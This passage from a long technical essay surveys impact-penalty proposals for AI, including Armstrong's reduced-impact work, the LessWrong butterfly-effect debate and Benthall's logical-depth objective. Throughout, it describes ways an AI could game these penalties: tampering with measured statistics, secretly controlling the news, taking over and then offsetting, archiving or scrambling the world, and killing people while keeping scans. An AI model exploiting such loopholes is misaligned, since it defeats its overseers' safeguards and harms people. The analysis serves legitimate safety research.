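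Armstrong concedes that a capable disciple could take over while holding growth steady or, more plausibly, tamper with the growth statistics. He relies on a takeover being unlikely, because the reward stops rising at a thousand paperclips, so the master has very little to gain from one, and each further measurement makes it harder to take over without disturbing something. He also admits that the groups could be badly drawn, lumping together worlds people would find very different or separating worlds they would regard as the same.

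The master should also estimate P₁(W) and P₀(W) separately before subtracting one from the other. Suppose it is sure that the disciple's existence will change which of 100 stretches of coast a hurricane hits, but has no idea which stretch the hurricane would hit in either case. Both forecasts then give each stretch a probability of 1%, and the difference is zero. If the master instead estimated the difference between the two outcomes directly, it would expect a large difference, because the hurricane will almost certainly land somewhere else.

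K(w|h) has this problem because it compares one world with one history. If carrying a box past an open window eventually changes a million unpredictable bits in a detailed weather record, the penalty for the delivery is a million bits, even though nobody could have predicted or intended the new weather. Comparing forecasts instead would not penalize that change.

### Describing one forecast from the other

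Coarse-graining requires someone to write a list of measurements. Armstrong instead penalizes the extra information needed to describe each forecast given the other, which requires no such list. A forecast is a table of probabilities, and K(P₁) is the complexity of the table P₁.

Armstrong rejects the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory as a penalty because it compares the two forecasts world by world, and the worlds likely under one are unlikely under the other. The divergence is the sum over all worlds of P₁(w) · log(P₁(w)/P₀(w)), which gives the average number of bits wasted by a code designed for P₀ when the worlds come from P₁. It is infinite if P₀(w) is zero for any world where P₁(w) is not, so every disciple would receive an infinite penalty. This objection applies when worlds are fully described. When they are sorted into the three growth groups, the divergence works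 well enough, at about 0.0005 bits for the quiet disciple and 0.85 bits for the one that seizes factories.

One forecast can have a short description given the other even if the two have no worlds in common. For example, "take every world in P₀ and add a disciple and a thousand paperclips" would be a short program for turning P₀ into the other forecast.

Roughly, Armstrong wants two things. P₁ and P₀ should be about equally complex, so that the disciple makes the expected future neither simpler nor more complicated, and describing P₀ should take very little once P₁ is known. Together these amount to a small information distance. By the chain rule, up to logarithmic terms,

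K(P₀) + K(P₁|P₀) = K(P₁) + K(P₀|P₁).

If K(P₀) and K(P₁) are nearly equal and K(P₀|P₁) is small, then K(P₁|P₀) must also be small. A disciple that erased everything in the world would fail both conditions, because P₁ would be far simpler than P₀ and contain little information about it.

Armstrong worries about the source code because the master chose S and computed P₁ itself, so anyone who can rerun the master on its evidence can reproduce both. Erasing S doesn't remove the master from the world. If a program can find the master and its evidence in the worlds that P₀ describes, then "run it again with X = 1" is a complete and very short description of P₁. It is equally short whether the disciple makes a few paperclips or turns the planet into computers. Describing P₀ in terms of P₁ offers no more protection if the worlds of P₁ also preserve the master and its evidence, because "run it again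 with X = 0" yields P₀.

As a remedy, he suggests requiring descriptions considerably shorter than the source code, perhaps by allowing lossy compression of the forecast. But something then has to determine which information to discard. Keeping GDP and dropping the positions of atoms is coarse-graining again, and there is no guarantee that keeping whatever compresses best will preserve the things people care about.

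### From the post to the paper

Armstrong and Levinstein turned these ideas into a paper. They kept the general form, a bounded task reward minus a weighted penalty. They also kept the random event, which is now a signal that passes through an unstable gas before it can switch the AI on. A single AI replaces the master and disciple, and the reference is the world in which that AI never came on.

In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein note a complication with this reference: if the signal fails, the engineers will probably try again. In the extreme case, the AI turns on a minute later in the reference world and conquers it too, so the two forecasts agree and the conquest carries almost no penalty. They point to methods elsewhere for making the AI disregard such attempts. They also put the AI in a sealed box, mainly so that onlookers can't see whether it is on. Otherwise, the onlookers' reactions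 would make the two worlds differ before the AI had done anything.

Coarse-graining remains, with "twenty billion questions" instead of the post's twenty million. The variables include the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. Io's rotation matters to few people, but only an immensely powerful AI could alter it, so a change in it would be a good warning sign. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 266 yes-or-no questions, there are more than 10^80 groups, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe.

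The formula Armstrong and Levinstein suggest works badly with so many groups. The post added up the differences between the forecasts, whereas the paper takes the largest difference for any single group. Suppose a million groups are equally likely without the AI, and the AI moves the world into a million different groups, again equally likely. Each difference is then one in a million, although the forecasts have nothing in common and the sum would be 2. They illustrate the idea with a box in a space that has one dimension for each variable, which suggests a limit on each variable. That would be a better rule than a limit on each group. They also write that the penalty has no upper bound, but a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1.

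The paper replaces the description-length test with a short passage on divergences, which confirms that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite here and suggests that certain bounded alternatives might work. The paper keeps the post's idea of comparing only the overall shape of the two forecasts, with the warning that an AI might produce a future that is formally similar to P₀ but optimized for its own goal.

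Another idea from the post was that knowing whether the AI exists should matter less than knowing other facts about the world. Armstrong had trouble making this precise. After compression, every bit of evidence is equally informative, so the name of the next US president counts for no more than the name of a plant in Armstrong's garden. The paper instead measures importance by consequences. It takes a large set of utility functions, meant to include roughly everything humans might care about, and measures how much learning that the AI is on changes the expected value of any of them. This gives the president more weight than the plant, but it requires the kind of list of human concerns that a general penalty was supposed to replace.

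The undetectability penalty is new in the paper. An ideal observer looks at a random sample of the world's data about 50 years later and tries to tell whether the AI ever ran. An AI that has reorganized the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample is enough to detect it, while a quiet one leaves few traces. The formula sets the penalty equal to the smallest fraction of the data at which the evidence reaches odds of about ten to one. This has the wrong sign, because the fraction is smallest for the most conspicuous AI, which would therefore receive the smallest penalty. The formula should use something that falls as the fraction grows, such as one minus the fraction.

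The paper's most useful idea about baselines comes from its attempt to get useful work out of a low-impact AI. The AI picks one of a thousand stocks, and if that stock beats all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. Without the AI, a random choice would have led to the same announcement one time in a thousand. Armstrong and Levinstein condition both forecasts, with and without the AI, on the announcement, so the reference history is one in which the AI stayed off and the owners picked the best stock by chance.

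This removes the nursing robot's reason for offsetting. The reference becomes the set of worlds in which the robot stayed off and the patient happened to recover, so her survival is not a deviation, and killing her is a large one. The method works only if such a recovery is reasonably likely. If only one untreated patient in a billion survives, the worlds in which she does may be odd in other ways, and the robot would have to imitate those oddities too. The method also leaves the content of the AI's message unchecked when the designers condition on the message itself, as in another version in the paper.

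Another proposal uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other, and each evaluates its impact only in worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so a correct coordinate has almost no effect and incurs almost no penalty. Because both AIs are actually on, the laser hits. This works only while neither AI can observe the other. If they are robots that can meet, each has to act as though the other were off even when it can see that the other is on, and their behaviour becomes undefined.

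### Butterfly effects and the incentive to take control

The best-known objection appeared in the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such an AI would end up deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale. Anything it does, however small, has consequences that keep growing. With a large penalty on every departure from the reference, the AI would try to cancel those consequences and force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI. He thought that weighting the measurements differently would not help, because a penalty over the whole world would obviously produce an AI that exerts a great deal of power.

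This is offsetting on a planetary scale. In one example from the thread, an AI's answer to a question makes somebody sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then breaks out and destroys Florida itself, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

Paul Christiano, who helped Armstrong with the post, shared the pessimism about the proposal but not the argument for it. He first pointed out that the AI can always do nothing. If the task reward lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing carries no penalty, the AI will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1, because that plan would score worse than doing nothing. This rules out a takeover as long as the coarse-graining reliably gives it a penalty above 1. The penalty must also be smaller than the reward for some useful plan, or the AI will do nothing useful.

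His second point was that the penalty depends on what the AI can predict. Suppose the hurricane depends on a million small events, including the sneeze, and flipping any one of them switches it on or off. If even one of the others is a fair coin toss, the hurricane has a 50% probability with or without the sneeze, so the two forecasts agree and there is nothing to cancel. The other events don't have to be that uncertain. If the AI is 99% sure of each of 1,000 independent events, the sneeze changes the probability of a hurricane by 0.98^1,000, or about two in a billion.

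A commenter called Wedrifid replied with an example of a large effect that an AI could foresee. Researchers ask the AI whether a certain program ever halts. The answer settles a mathematical theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer would also change what the researchers do next. Yudkowsky agreed that one predictable effect of this kind was enough to make the argument.

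Christiano replied by narrowing the coarse-graining so that the penalty would count only the world outside the AI's box during the next hour. Halfway through the hour, someone destroys everything in the box except a small memory that holds the answer, and nobody reads the answer until the hour is over. The energy source then lies outside the period the penalty covers, so the AI has no reason to prevent it. Yudkowsky asked whether this differed from an AI with a one-hour horizon, a short output and a bomb under the computer. Christiano called it a formal version of "stay in the box" and said he had defended it only to show that butterfly effects were not the problem with it. He doubted that anyone could define low impact for an AI that also does useful work in the world.

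Another reply in the thread, evidently by Armstrong, proposes still measuring the whole world but taking the maximum over all measurements and all moments instead of an average. With an average, an AI could offset one large disturbance with many small improvements elsewhere. With the maximum, an AI that seized control and then restored everything would still be penalized for the moment it seized control. If the AI could trace its effect on even one chaotic measurement, it would receive a large penalty for acting and so would do nothing. He admitted that this would not protect against some kinds of "miracle science".

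Christiano's second point seems right for effects that the AI can't predict, which include most of what people mean by butterfly effects. The point becomes weaker as the AI gets better at prediction, because the AI can foresee more of its side effects and might want to cancel them. It will suppress those effects if doing so carries a lower penalty than leaving them alone. For example, if making paperclips openly carries a penalty of 0.6, and making them while secretly controlling the news carries a penalty of 0.3, the AI controls the news, even though both plans score better than doing nothing.

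With K(w|h) and a single detailed inaction history, Yudkowsky's objection applies in full. The penalty then includes every chaotic bit, whether or not the agent could have predicted it. An agent that could steer the weather back onto the reference path could avoid the million bits from the open window, and its penalty would cover only the description of whatever the steering machinery leaves behind.

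## Rewarding dependence on human history

A designer can also use the reference history in the opposite way, by rewarding the agent for a world that builds on it. Benthall proposed such a reward in *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, posted on the forum LessWrong under the name sbenthall on 14 September 2014. He had just heard the philosopher Nick Bostrom speak at Berkeley, and he asked what people should program a "supercontroller" to optimize, using the term for anything arbitrarily good at achieving one objective.

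Benthall wants to avoid the end of human history, in which the machine kills everyone, wipes out all memory of them and makes paperclips. He therefore uses h to describe humanity when the machine starts, and u for a future state of the universe (the w of earlier sections). The objective should be high only if u carries on from h. Algorithmic mutual information would measure how many bits the two share, but Benthall wants to credit the long process that produced humanity, so he measures computing time instead.

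### Logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. Charles Bennett introduced a measure called logical depth that includes running time. The logical depth of a string x, D(x), is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest program that prints x. Without the length limit, a program could print any string quickly by containing it. The allowance s is needed because the shortest program may be extremely slow even when a slightly longer one is fast.

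Three strings of a million binary digits show the difference from K:

- A million zeros are shallow. A very short program prints them in about a million steps.
- A million coin tosses are also shallow. The program that contains them in full is already about as short as possible, and it too takes about a million steps.
- The first million-digit string that no program shorter than a million bits can print within 10^30 steps is deep. Such a string exists because there are more million-digit strings than shorter programs. A fairly short program can find it by running every shorter program for 10^30 steps and crossing off the results. Any program that prints it within 10^30 steps is at least a million bits long, so it is far too long to count.

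Benthall's own example of a deeper string lists the answers to satisfiability problems, which ask whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. The string is less deep than it sounds, because an ordinary computer can find the first million answers in hours. The first million formulas in an orderly list are each only about 20 bits long, so trying every choice takes at most about a million attempts per formula, or 10^12 in all.

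Complexity Explorer, a site with online courses, describes deep objects as "containing internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history". *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) proposes depth as the answer. It contrasts the "heat death" of a closed system, which settles into a uniform, lifeless state, with the biosphere, which organized itself over geological time.

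Bennett proved that depth can't grow quickly, a result known as the slow growth law. Suppose a short program turns x into y in t steps. Running a fast, nearly shortest program for x, followed by this one, prints y in about D(x) + t steps, so D(y) can't be much larger than that, provided the allowance s grows by the length of the added program. (If the added program discards information, the argument needs Bennett's exact definition, which admits any program that can't itself be compressed by more than s bits.) But depth can disappear at once, since blanking a deep string leaves a shallow one. This asymmetry makes depth an attractive measure of what extinction would destroy.

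Relative depth, D(x/y), is the depth of x when the computer receives y as free input. If y is an earlier stage of the process that produced x, only the steps after y count toward the depth.

### From a ratio to a difference

Benthall first proposed maximizing

f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u).

The formula rewards computation that does not draw on human history, though he expected it to punish such computation so severely that the machine might become needlessly hostile to extraterrestrial life. Suppose, for illustration, that computing h takes 1,000 units of time and continuing human history takes another 9,000. Then D(u) is 10,000 and D(u/h) is 9,000, so the ratio is 0.9. If the machine instead erases humanity and spends 10,000 units on something unrelated, h does not help compute the result, so both depths are 10,000 and the ratio is 1.

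During the discussion, Benthall suspected that he had the mathematics wrong and suggested K(u/h), the conditional complexity of earlier sections, as a possible simpler measure. Maximizing it would fill the universe with random noise, which is the hardest thing to describe from any history. Minimizing it would give the penalty K(w|h), which is close to zero for an erased world. Benthall had hoped the measure would favor a world where everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition, but in the same comment he doubted that such a world was as much of a utopia as he had claimed.

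He then tried

(D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u).

This gives the continuation a score of (1,000 + 9,000)/10,000 = 1 and the unrelated computation a score of 1.1, so the order is still wrong. A later record of humanity, h′, leaves less to compute than h does, although Benthall had assumed it would leave u deeper. If h′ already contains 5,000 of the 10,000 units, only 5,000 remain, compared with 9,000 from h.

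He also considered minimizing D(u/h) alone, but worried about "globe-flattening shallowness", since a blank world is quick to compute from anything. Finally, he suggested maximizing

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h),

and remarked that it was like the opposite of his original proposal. This difference is the computing time that a copy of h saves. He adopted it ten days later in a second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*.

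The second post compares two futures of equal depth. In Q, human life and culture continue for a few thousand years, perhaps at a higher speed. In R, crystals cover the Earth and power the production of self-replicating "grey goo". Starting from h saves a lot of work in computing Q and none in computing R, so Q scores higher.

A commenter objected that humanity built the machine that produced R, so R also depends on human history. Benthall answered that this counts only if the most efficient way to compute R passes through humanity. That seems correct, since depth measures the fastest plausible route to a state, which may differ from how the state actually arose.

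The invented units give the following scores, with 1 unit for copying or printing a string.

| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | D(u/h)/D(u) | (D(h)+D(u/h))/D(u) | D(u)−D(u/h) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human history continues | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.9 | 1 | 1,000 |
| An unrelated computation replaces humanity | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Humanity is frozen beside an unrelated computation | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.9 | 1 | 1,000 |
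| Everything stops at h | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.001 | 999 |

The difference ranks the replacement of humanity last, as Benthall intended. But it can't distinguish a continuing history from a frozen one, and the penalty for stopping everything is only the single unit for copying.

### Brains, factories and one-time pads

Commenters on the first post described several futures that use human material without preserving human life in any form people would want. One commenter, Manfred, asked why the machine should not overwrite a human brain so that its neurons encode the running times of every program that halts in less than a googolplex of steps. Benthall replied that this would greatly increase D(u), the denominator, and so lower the ratio. But Manfred's objection to the ratio still holds, because if h doesn't help with the calculation, D(u/h) increases almost as much as D(u) and the ratio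 approaches 1.

Benthall next considered a future in which living people are the parts of a computer, each mechanically following rules. He named it the Universal Chinese Turing Factory, after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions he doesn't understand. He thought the factory would score badly when it solved generic puzzles, because its depth would owe little to its parts being human. In the art-making world, by contrast, the human condition would be part of the algorithm.

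The commenter saw no reason to expect the two worlds to differ in depth at the level of fundamental physics. The factory looks simple only in a description that includes people and rules but not atoms. If the designer measures depth at that higher level, the machine will look for whatever arrangement extracts the most deep computation from people, which need not resemble art. The final formula doesn't solve this problem, because the factory keeps its workers alive, so a copy of h saves about the same 1,000 units in computing the factory as in computing the art-making world.

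The most damaging technical objection to the ratio uses a one-time pad, a cipher that takes the exclusive-or of a message and an equally long key of random digits. The resulting ciphertext looks random to anyone without the key, but anyone who has it can recover the message. In the commenter's example, a spy called Alice sends a deep message to her own side, and her opponent Bob intercepts it. The ciphertext is deep to readers who have the key but shallow to Bob, because he lacks it.

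The same trick works with h as the key. Suppose the machine takes a result that needs 9,000 units of computing, scrambles it with random digits from the human record, and fills the universe with the ciphertext. Without h, the shortest program contains the ciphertext in full and prints it in 1 unit. With h, a far shorter program can compute the result and then scramble it, which takes about 9,000 units. Only nearly shortest programs count, so the printing program no longer counts once h is available, and the string becomes deeper. The ratio of the depth with h to the depth without it is then about 9,000, although Benthall had said it would always be between 0 and 1. The commenter suggested that a machine could hide deep results in cultural artefacts by changing them slightly, and that the changes would look like noise to anyone without the originals.

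Benthall replied that h is deep, unlike a random key. He also argued that an incompressible string y can't affect depth, so D(x/y) is about the same as D(x). This is true when y is unrelated to x, but the ciphertext was made from y. A deep record can also contain many random digits, such as the genetic differences between people or the results of accidents. The objection therefore applies to both ratios. It does not apply to the difference, which Benthall suggested in the same reply and which gives the ciphertext 1 − 9,000 = −8,999.

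Another commenter worried that D(u/h) would be infinite or undefined after an event that nobody could predict from h alone, such as the AI killing everyone using an astronomical phenomenon that h leaves out. D(u/h) would be finite, because the program for u can contain a description of whatever h leaves out.

### The stubbed toe

Another objection is that the formula gives no reason to expect a future where a person avoids stubbing a toe a minute from now to score higher than one where they stub it. The commenter who raised this could think of many similar pairs, so a small step that raises the score could easily make life worse. A designer therefore couldn't test the objective on a weak AI, because the AI wouldn't improve anyone's welfare. The designer would have to give the objective to a powerful machine without knowing whether it would work.

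Benthall answered that he was trying to preserve human existence, and that humanity survives even though people stub their toes all the time. The commenter thought protecting humanity was the harder problem, because it means ranking human survival above everything a powerful and inventive machine might come up with, while the toe example requires comparing only two futures. The commenter also imagined that people might produce the most depth while in pain, because pain makes them think frantically, in which case the machine would create many people and torture them.

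Benthall is right that an objective can prevent extinction without ranking minor injuries. But his objective can't be tested on a small scale, because the smallest case it covers is the fate of humanity.

### Whether the difference prevents extinction

By the end of the first discussion, Benthall claimed only that a supercontroller with his objective would not be an existential threat, though it might not create a good future. One of his reasons was that D(u) is so hard to compute that computing it would bog the machine down. A commenter replied that any hard-to-compute objective has this advantage. In the second post, Benthall gives up this defence by assuming a machine with practically unlimited computing power. He distinguishes objectives under which humans survive from the smaller group under which their lives are also acceptable, and places g in at least the larger group.

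The slow growth argument shows why this fails. One way to compute any u is to compute h first and then u from h, so, up to small corrections,

D(u) ≤ D(h) + D(u/h), and therefore D(u) − D(u/h) ≤ D(h).

The score cannot exceed the depth of the original record. Benthall had written roughly the same inequality in the first discussion without drawing this conclusion. Because h is fixed when the machine starts, D(h) is a constant, and a universe that stops at that moment already scores almost the maximum, so another million years of human history would add almost nothing.

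Commenters found several such futures without using the inequality. In one, the machine puts people into stasis pods and superheats the Moon. Benthall replied that heat increases entropy, not depth, and that the machine would do better to freeze humanity and create fractal grey goo. By his own estimate, D(u/h) would then be about D(u) − D(h), which makes the score D(h), so freezing humanity is enough and the goo adds nothing to it. When someone asked about killing everyone and keeping their brain scans on a hard drive, he compared this to freezing the ill until a cure exists and said it still counted as maintaining human existence.

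Another commenter predicted that the machine would repeatedly apply a hash function to h and tile the universe with the results. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of digits that look random. Benthall said that much depended on whether the hashed value was algorithmically random, which is a fair point about an ordinary hash. A program can contain a 256-bit result directly without being any longer, so it doesn't need h and the score is about zero. The attack works if the machine instead scrambles the whole record reversibly. Computing the scrambled version still requires the work that went into h, so the score is about D(h), even though the universe contains no people and no readable trace of them.

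The objective therefore gives the machine a reason to preserve the information in h, or something computed from all of it, but no reason to keep anyone alive. It rules out only extinctions that also destroy h, such as R.

Benthall realized that the fastest route to a state might depend on something inessential about humanity. He proposed replacing D with D*, an average of the running times of all programs that print a string, weighted toward simpler programs. He hoped this would at least slightly favor futures that continue whatever ethical process people care about, such as working out what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

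An ordinary average of this kind is infinite for every string. Let B(k) be the longest running time of any program of at most k bits that eventually halts. Putting that slowest program in front of one that prints x gives a program only a constant number of bits longer than the slowest one. If weights halve for each extra bit, this combined program contributes about B(k)/2^k to the average, which grows without bound because B(k) grows faster than any computable function. D* − D* would then be infinity minus infinity. Averaging the reciprocals of the running times and inverting the result would avoid this.

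A commenter on the second post pointed out that the proposal depended almost entirely on h. If the designers could specify everything essential about humanity, they could directly forbid the machine from letting humanity cease to exist. Benthall replied that h can include anything that might be relevant, from DNA and neural architecture to the whole record of human culture, without isolating what is essential, because human values will be somewhere in it. VAuroch, another commenter, doubted that this was much easier, since the designers could be sure of including everything important only by including everything unimportant too.

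## Whether few bits mean little harm

A penalty in bits, whether K(w|h) or information distance, protects the world only if three premises hold:

- Every side effect is a change from the reference history h to the resulting world w.
- Every change takes bits to describe.
- Worse side effects take more bits than milder ones.

Side effects are changes by definition, as long as the record covers everything the agent might damage and the baseline is sensible. But most changes are harmless. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that any action changes the world in an enormous number of ways at the level of atoms, most of them insignificant.

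The premise that changes take bits to describe holds for most possible worlds, because there are few short programs. The world of 1,000 random bytes has 2^8,000 possible states, and almost all of them are thousands of bits away from any particular h. But an agent follows a program rather than picking a state at random, and programs can lead to the rare states with short descriptions.

The premise that worse effects take more bits to describe fails even in simple cases. Suppose a record marks each of 8 billion people as alive or dead, and everyone is alive in h. Describing one death takes about 33 bits, because the description has to identify the person. Describing everyone's death takes only a short fixed program that identifies no one. Information distance doesn't help, because changing the record back to h also takes only a short fixed program. The number of bits depends on how hard a change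 is to single out, which is often hardest for small, particular changes.

Changes that take the same number of bits to describe can also do very different amounts of harm. In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that runs through a shallow pool and kicks a bucket of water into it. The robot can refill the bucket from the pool, but the balance of salts will be slightly different. If it was just a bucket of water, nobody minds. If someone had balanced the salts for an industrial process, the refill is useless, and if it was the last bath water of a widow's husband, no refill can replace it. The water changes in the same way in all three cases. Adding the widow's diary to h would not raise the penalty, because extra input can only shorten the description of w, up to a constant.

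### Laws, policy and elapsed time

These examples have a general explanation that isn't limited to small invented worlds. Let h be a complete record of the world when the agent starts. Let F be a program for the laws of nature, which computes the next state from the current state and the agent's action. Let π be the agent's policy, a program that picks an action in each state, and let t be the number of steps that have passed.

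If the laws are deterministic, anyone with h can compute w by running π and F in turn, t times. A program that does this contains F, π, t and a fixed loop, so

K(w|h) ≤ K(F) + K(π) + K(t) + c.

No term on the right depends on how much of the world has changed. The elapsed time adds very few bits. A year contains about 3 × 10^16 nanoseconds, and writing that number in self-delimiting form takes about 67 bits. Writing the number for a billion years takes about 99.

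The policy term doesn't track harm either. Suppose the same planning program can be told either to "make one paperclip and stop" or to "make as many paperclips as possible". The two policies differ only in these instructions, which are about the same length. The upper bound on the penalty is therefore about the same whether the program makes one paperclip or covers the planet in them.

The main step of this derivation appears in a cosmology paper, *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* Tegmark (1996) argues there that if we know the laws of physics, the final state of a system has hardly more algorithmic information than its initial state, because a program can compute the initial state and then solve the equations of motion, however long that takes. Nobody seems to have published the bound for a side-effect penalty, although it needs only this step and the definition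 of conditional complexity.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of a short description producing large results. AlphaZero learned board games without human data, from the rules and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe. The trained models are large and play better than any human, but their Kolmogorov complexity is little higher than that of the rules and the algorithm.

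Even if an agent's policy is a neural network that takes up trillions of bits, K(π) may not leave room for a meaningful penalty. A complete record of the starting state, h, includes the agent's own memory, so a program can read the policy from h and only has to contain the policy's address. In a record of 10^30 bits, an address takes about 115 bits. Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* raises the same worry about source code, but for a forecast instead of one world. If h also contains a good physics library, the program can read the laws of physics from there too, and only has to contain the elapsed time and a few addresses.

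The same reasoning covers information distance if the laws also run backwards, meaning that no two states lead to the same next state. Treat the agent as part of the physical world, so that F moves the agent along with everything else. A program can then start from w, run the laws backwards for t steps and print h, which gives

K(h|w) ≤ K(F) + K(t) + c.

A program that contains F can find the previous state by trying every possible state until F turns one of them into the current state, so it doesn't need a separate description of the backward laws. This is why, as Finzi and colleagues note, a reversible function and its inverse have the same Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant. The search would be extremely slow, but K doesn't depend on running time.

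Backward laws also extend the bound to the inaction baseline, where h is the world as it would be now if the agent had stayed idle. The program runs h back to the starting state and then forward with the agent active.

Blanking all 1,000 cells seemed to lose 8,000 bits because the record contained only the cells. If the laws of nature are reversible, the old bytes still affect something, such as the motion of air molecules, and a complete record would include that too.

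With a complete record, then, the penalty is nearly the same for every plan, so weighting it by λ barely affects which plan the agent prefers. The article *low impact* describes the same failure at the other end of the scale. If every action incurs the maximum penalty, because every action has some influence on every particle, the agent behaves as though it had no penalty. With a complete record, plans would still differ by a few dozen bits, but switching to another universal computer could reverse those differences.

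### An archive and a scrambler

An agent can exploit this without a complete record of the universe, because two methods work with ordinary records and keep the number of bits low in both directions.

One way is to keep an archive. Suppose the world has a million cells, and an ordinary compressor can shrink their 8 million bits to 800,000, which fit into 100,000 cells. The agent writes the compressed archive into those cells and fills the other 900,000 with copies of a small paperclip pattern. A program can get from h to w by running the compressor and copying the pattern, and from w back to h by running the decompressor on the archive.

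If the compressor, decompressor and pattern together take 50,000 bits, the information distance is at most about 50,000 bits. Giving 2,800 scattered cells new random values would produce about the same distance. This limit doesn't grow with the size of the world, so in a large enough world even the normalised distance is close to zero. If the cells describe a city, compressing them turns its inhabitants into a file. Benthall's objective had a similar gap, because brain scans on a hard drive satisfied it.

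The archive loophole arises because K compares only strings. This property makes lossless changes of format harmless when the designer chooses an encoding. But the agent can also convert the world itself, for example by replacing people with files about them, and K gives the same result in both cases.

The other method is to scramble the world with a pseudorandom generator. Such a generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no reasonably fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on them.

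An agent could choose a 256-bit seed, stretch it to 8,000 bits with a pseudorandom generator, and replace the 1,000-cell world h with the exclusive-or of h and that string. About 996 of the cells would change, since each cell is one byte and stays the same only when the matching byte of the string is all zeros. A program that contains the seed can make the change, and running it again reverses it. The information distance is therefore about 256 bits plus the fixed length of the generator's code.

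Describing a change to 17 unrelated cells takes about as many bits as scrambling all 1,000 cells with a 256-bit seed. There are about 2^121 ways to choose 17 cells out of 1,000, so specifying which cells change takes about 121 bits. Their new values take 8 bits each, or 136 bits, for a total of about 257. In a world of a million cells, the seed is still 256 bits long, and scrambling every cell takes about as many bits to describe as rewriting ten.

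| Change to the 1,000-cell world | Cells changed | History to world | World to history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cell gets a new random value | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 17 cells get new random values | 17 | 257 | 257 |
| 100 scattered cells go up by one | 100 | 464 | 464 |
| Every cell goes up by one | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| A 256-bit seed scrambles every cell | about 996 | 256 | 256 |
| Every cell gets a fresh random byte | about 996 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

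(The figures leave out fixed code, and a byte of 255 goes up to 0.)

The rows about adding one show how this can affect an agent's choice. Suppose the cells are the codes of 1,000 lockers, and the task is to change the codes of 100 of them, scattered without a pattern and not listed in h. Adding one to only those 100 codes has a penalty of 464 bits, because the program has to specify which ones they are. Adding one to all 1,000 has a penalty of about 0. The agent therefore gets a lower penalty for changing every code, even though the other 900 owners can't open their lockers. Information distance stopped the agent from blanking every cell to complete a small task, but it doesn't stop this, because adding one is easy to reverse.

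A limit on running time doesn't increase the penalty for scrambling. Finzi and colleagues note that because the generator is fast, even the shortest program that has to finish quickly is at most as long as the seed plus a constant. Someone who sees only the scrambled cells can't find that program in any reasonable time, but its existence is enough to keep K small.

### The price of a stirred cup of tea

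The bound on K(w|h) assumed deterministic laws and a complete record. Real records leave out most of the details, and some events may be truly random. Let m be a list of all the missing details and chance outcomes that affect w. The bound then becomes

K(w|h) ≤ K(F) + K(π) + K(t) + K(m|h) + c.

The last term can be very large. Suppose the record divides a cup into 8 million cubes, each containing either tea or milk, with milk in a tenth of them. Before anyone stirs it, the milk lies on top, and a few bits describe the cup. After a robot stirs it thoroughly, the milk could be in any of the cubes, and h doesn't include the tiny currents that determined where it went, so specifying which cubes contain milk takes about 3.75 million bits.

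Describing one death in a record of 8 billion people takes 33 bits. Describing the stirred cup of tea takes more bits than describing 200,000 deaths scattered at random, and far more than the death of everyone. If λ is low enough to let the robot stir tea, the penalty gives people almost no protection.

Quantum mechanics could add bits in the same way. Tegmark imagines a physicist, Angélica, who measures the spins of many silver atoms. If quantum mechanics holds without exceptions, all possible lists of results occur in separate branches of the universe. One short description covers all the branches together, but describing the list that a particular Angélica sees takes about one bit per atom. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a reply to Tegmark, asks whether science deals with the whole or only with the information in a single branch. A side-effect penalty has to apply to a single branch,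 because its designers want to protect the things around them.

If the record is complete and the laws are deterministic, K(w|h) gives a very small penalty to both stirring tea and destroying a city. If the record is incomplete, the penalty is mostly noise, and destruction that follows a simple rule still adds little to it.

### Counting structure and leaving out noise

An obvious fix is to leave the noise out of the count. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, needed such a measure to study cream mixing into coffee. It had to be low when the liquids are separate, high while tendrils of cream are spreading, and low again when everything is mixed. Plain Kolmogorov complexity was unsuitable because it is highest for the mixed cup.

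Their solution is to smooth the picture first, for example by averaging over small regions, and then measure the complexity of the result, which they call apparent complexity. In their simulations, which used compressed file sizes in place of K, apparent complexity rose and then fell when the particles interacted. After smoothing, the stirred tea is an even light brown, which takes only a few bits to describe.

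Smoothing, though, requires someone to decide which information is incidental. Aaronson and colleagues raise this problem and answer that physics suggests natural choices. Forces act locally, and large features are easier to observe than small ones, so it makes sense to average over small regions of space.

That seems right for coffee but not for harm. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, so that the orbits of the planets shift noticeably within a billion years. If size determines what counts, killing every human is trivial compared with moving that much mass. A designer who wants to protect people must therefore smooth in a way that preserves information about them, which requires the same judgement about what matters as coarse-graining by a list of measurements.

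Algorithmic statistics offers a way to separate structure from noise without that choice. Kolmogorov proposed it in the 1970s, and Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, extends it to cases where the computer also receives extra information, which here would be h. The description of w has two parts:

- The model is a finite set S of possible worlds that includes w. Describing it takes K(S|h) bits.
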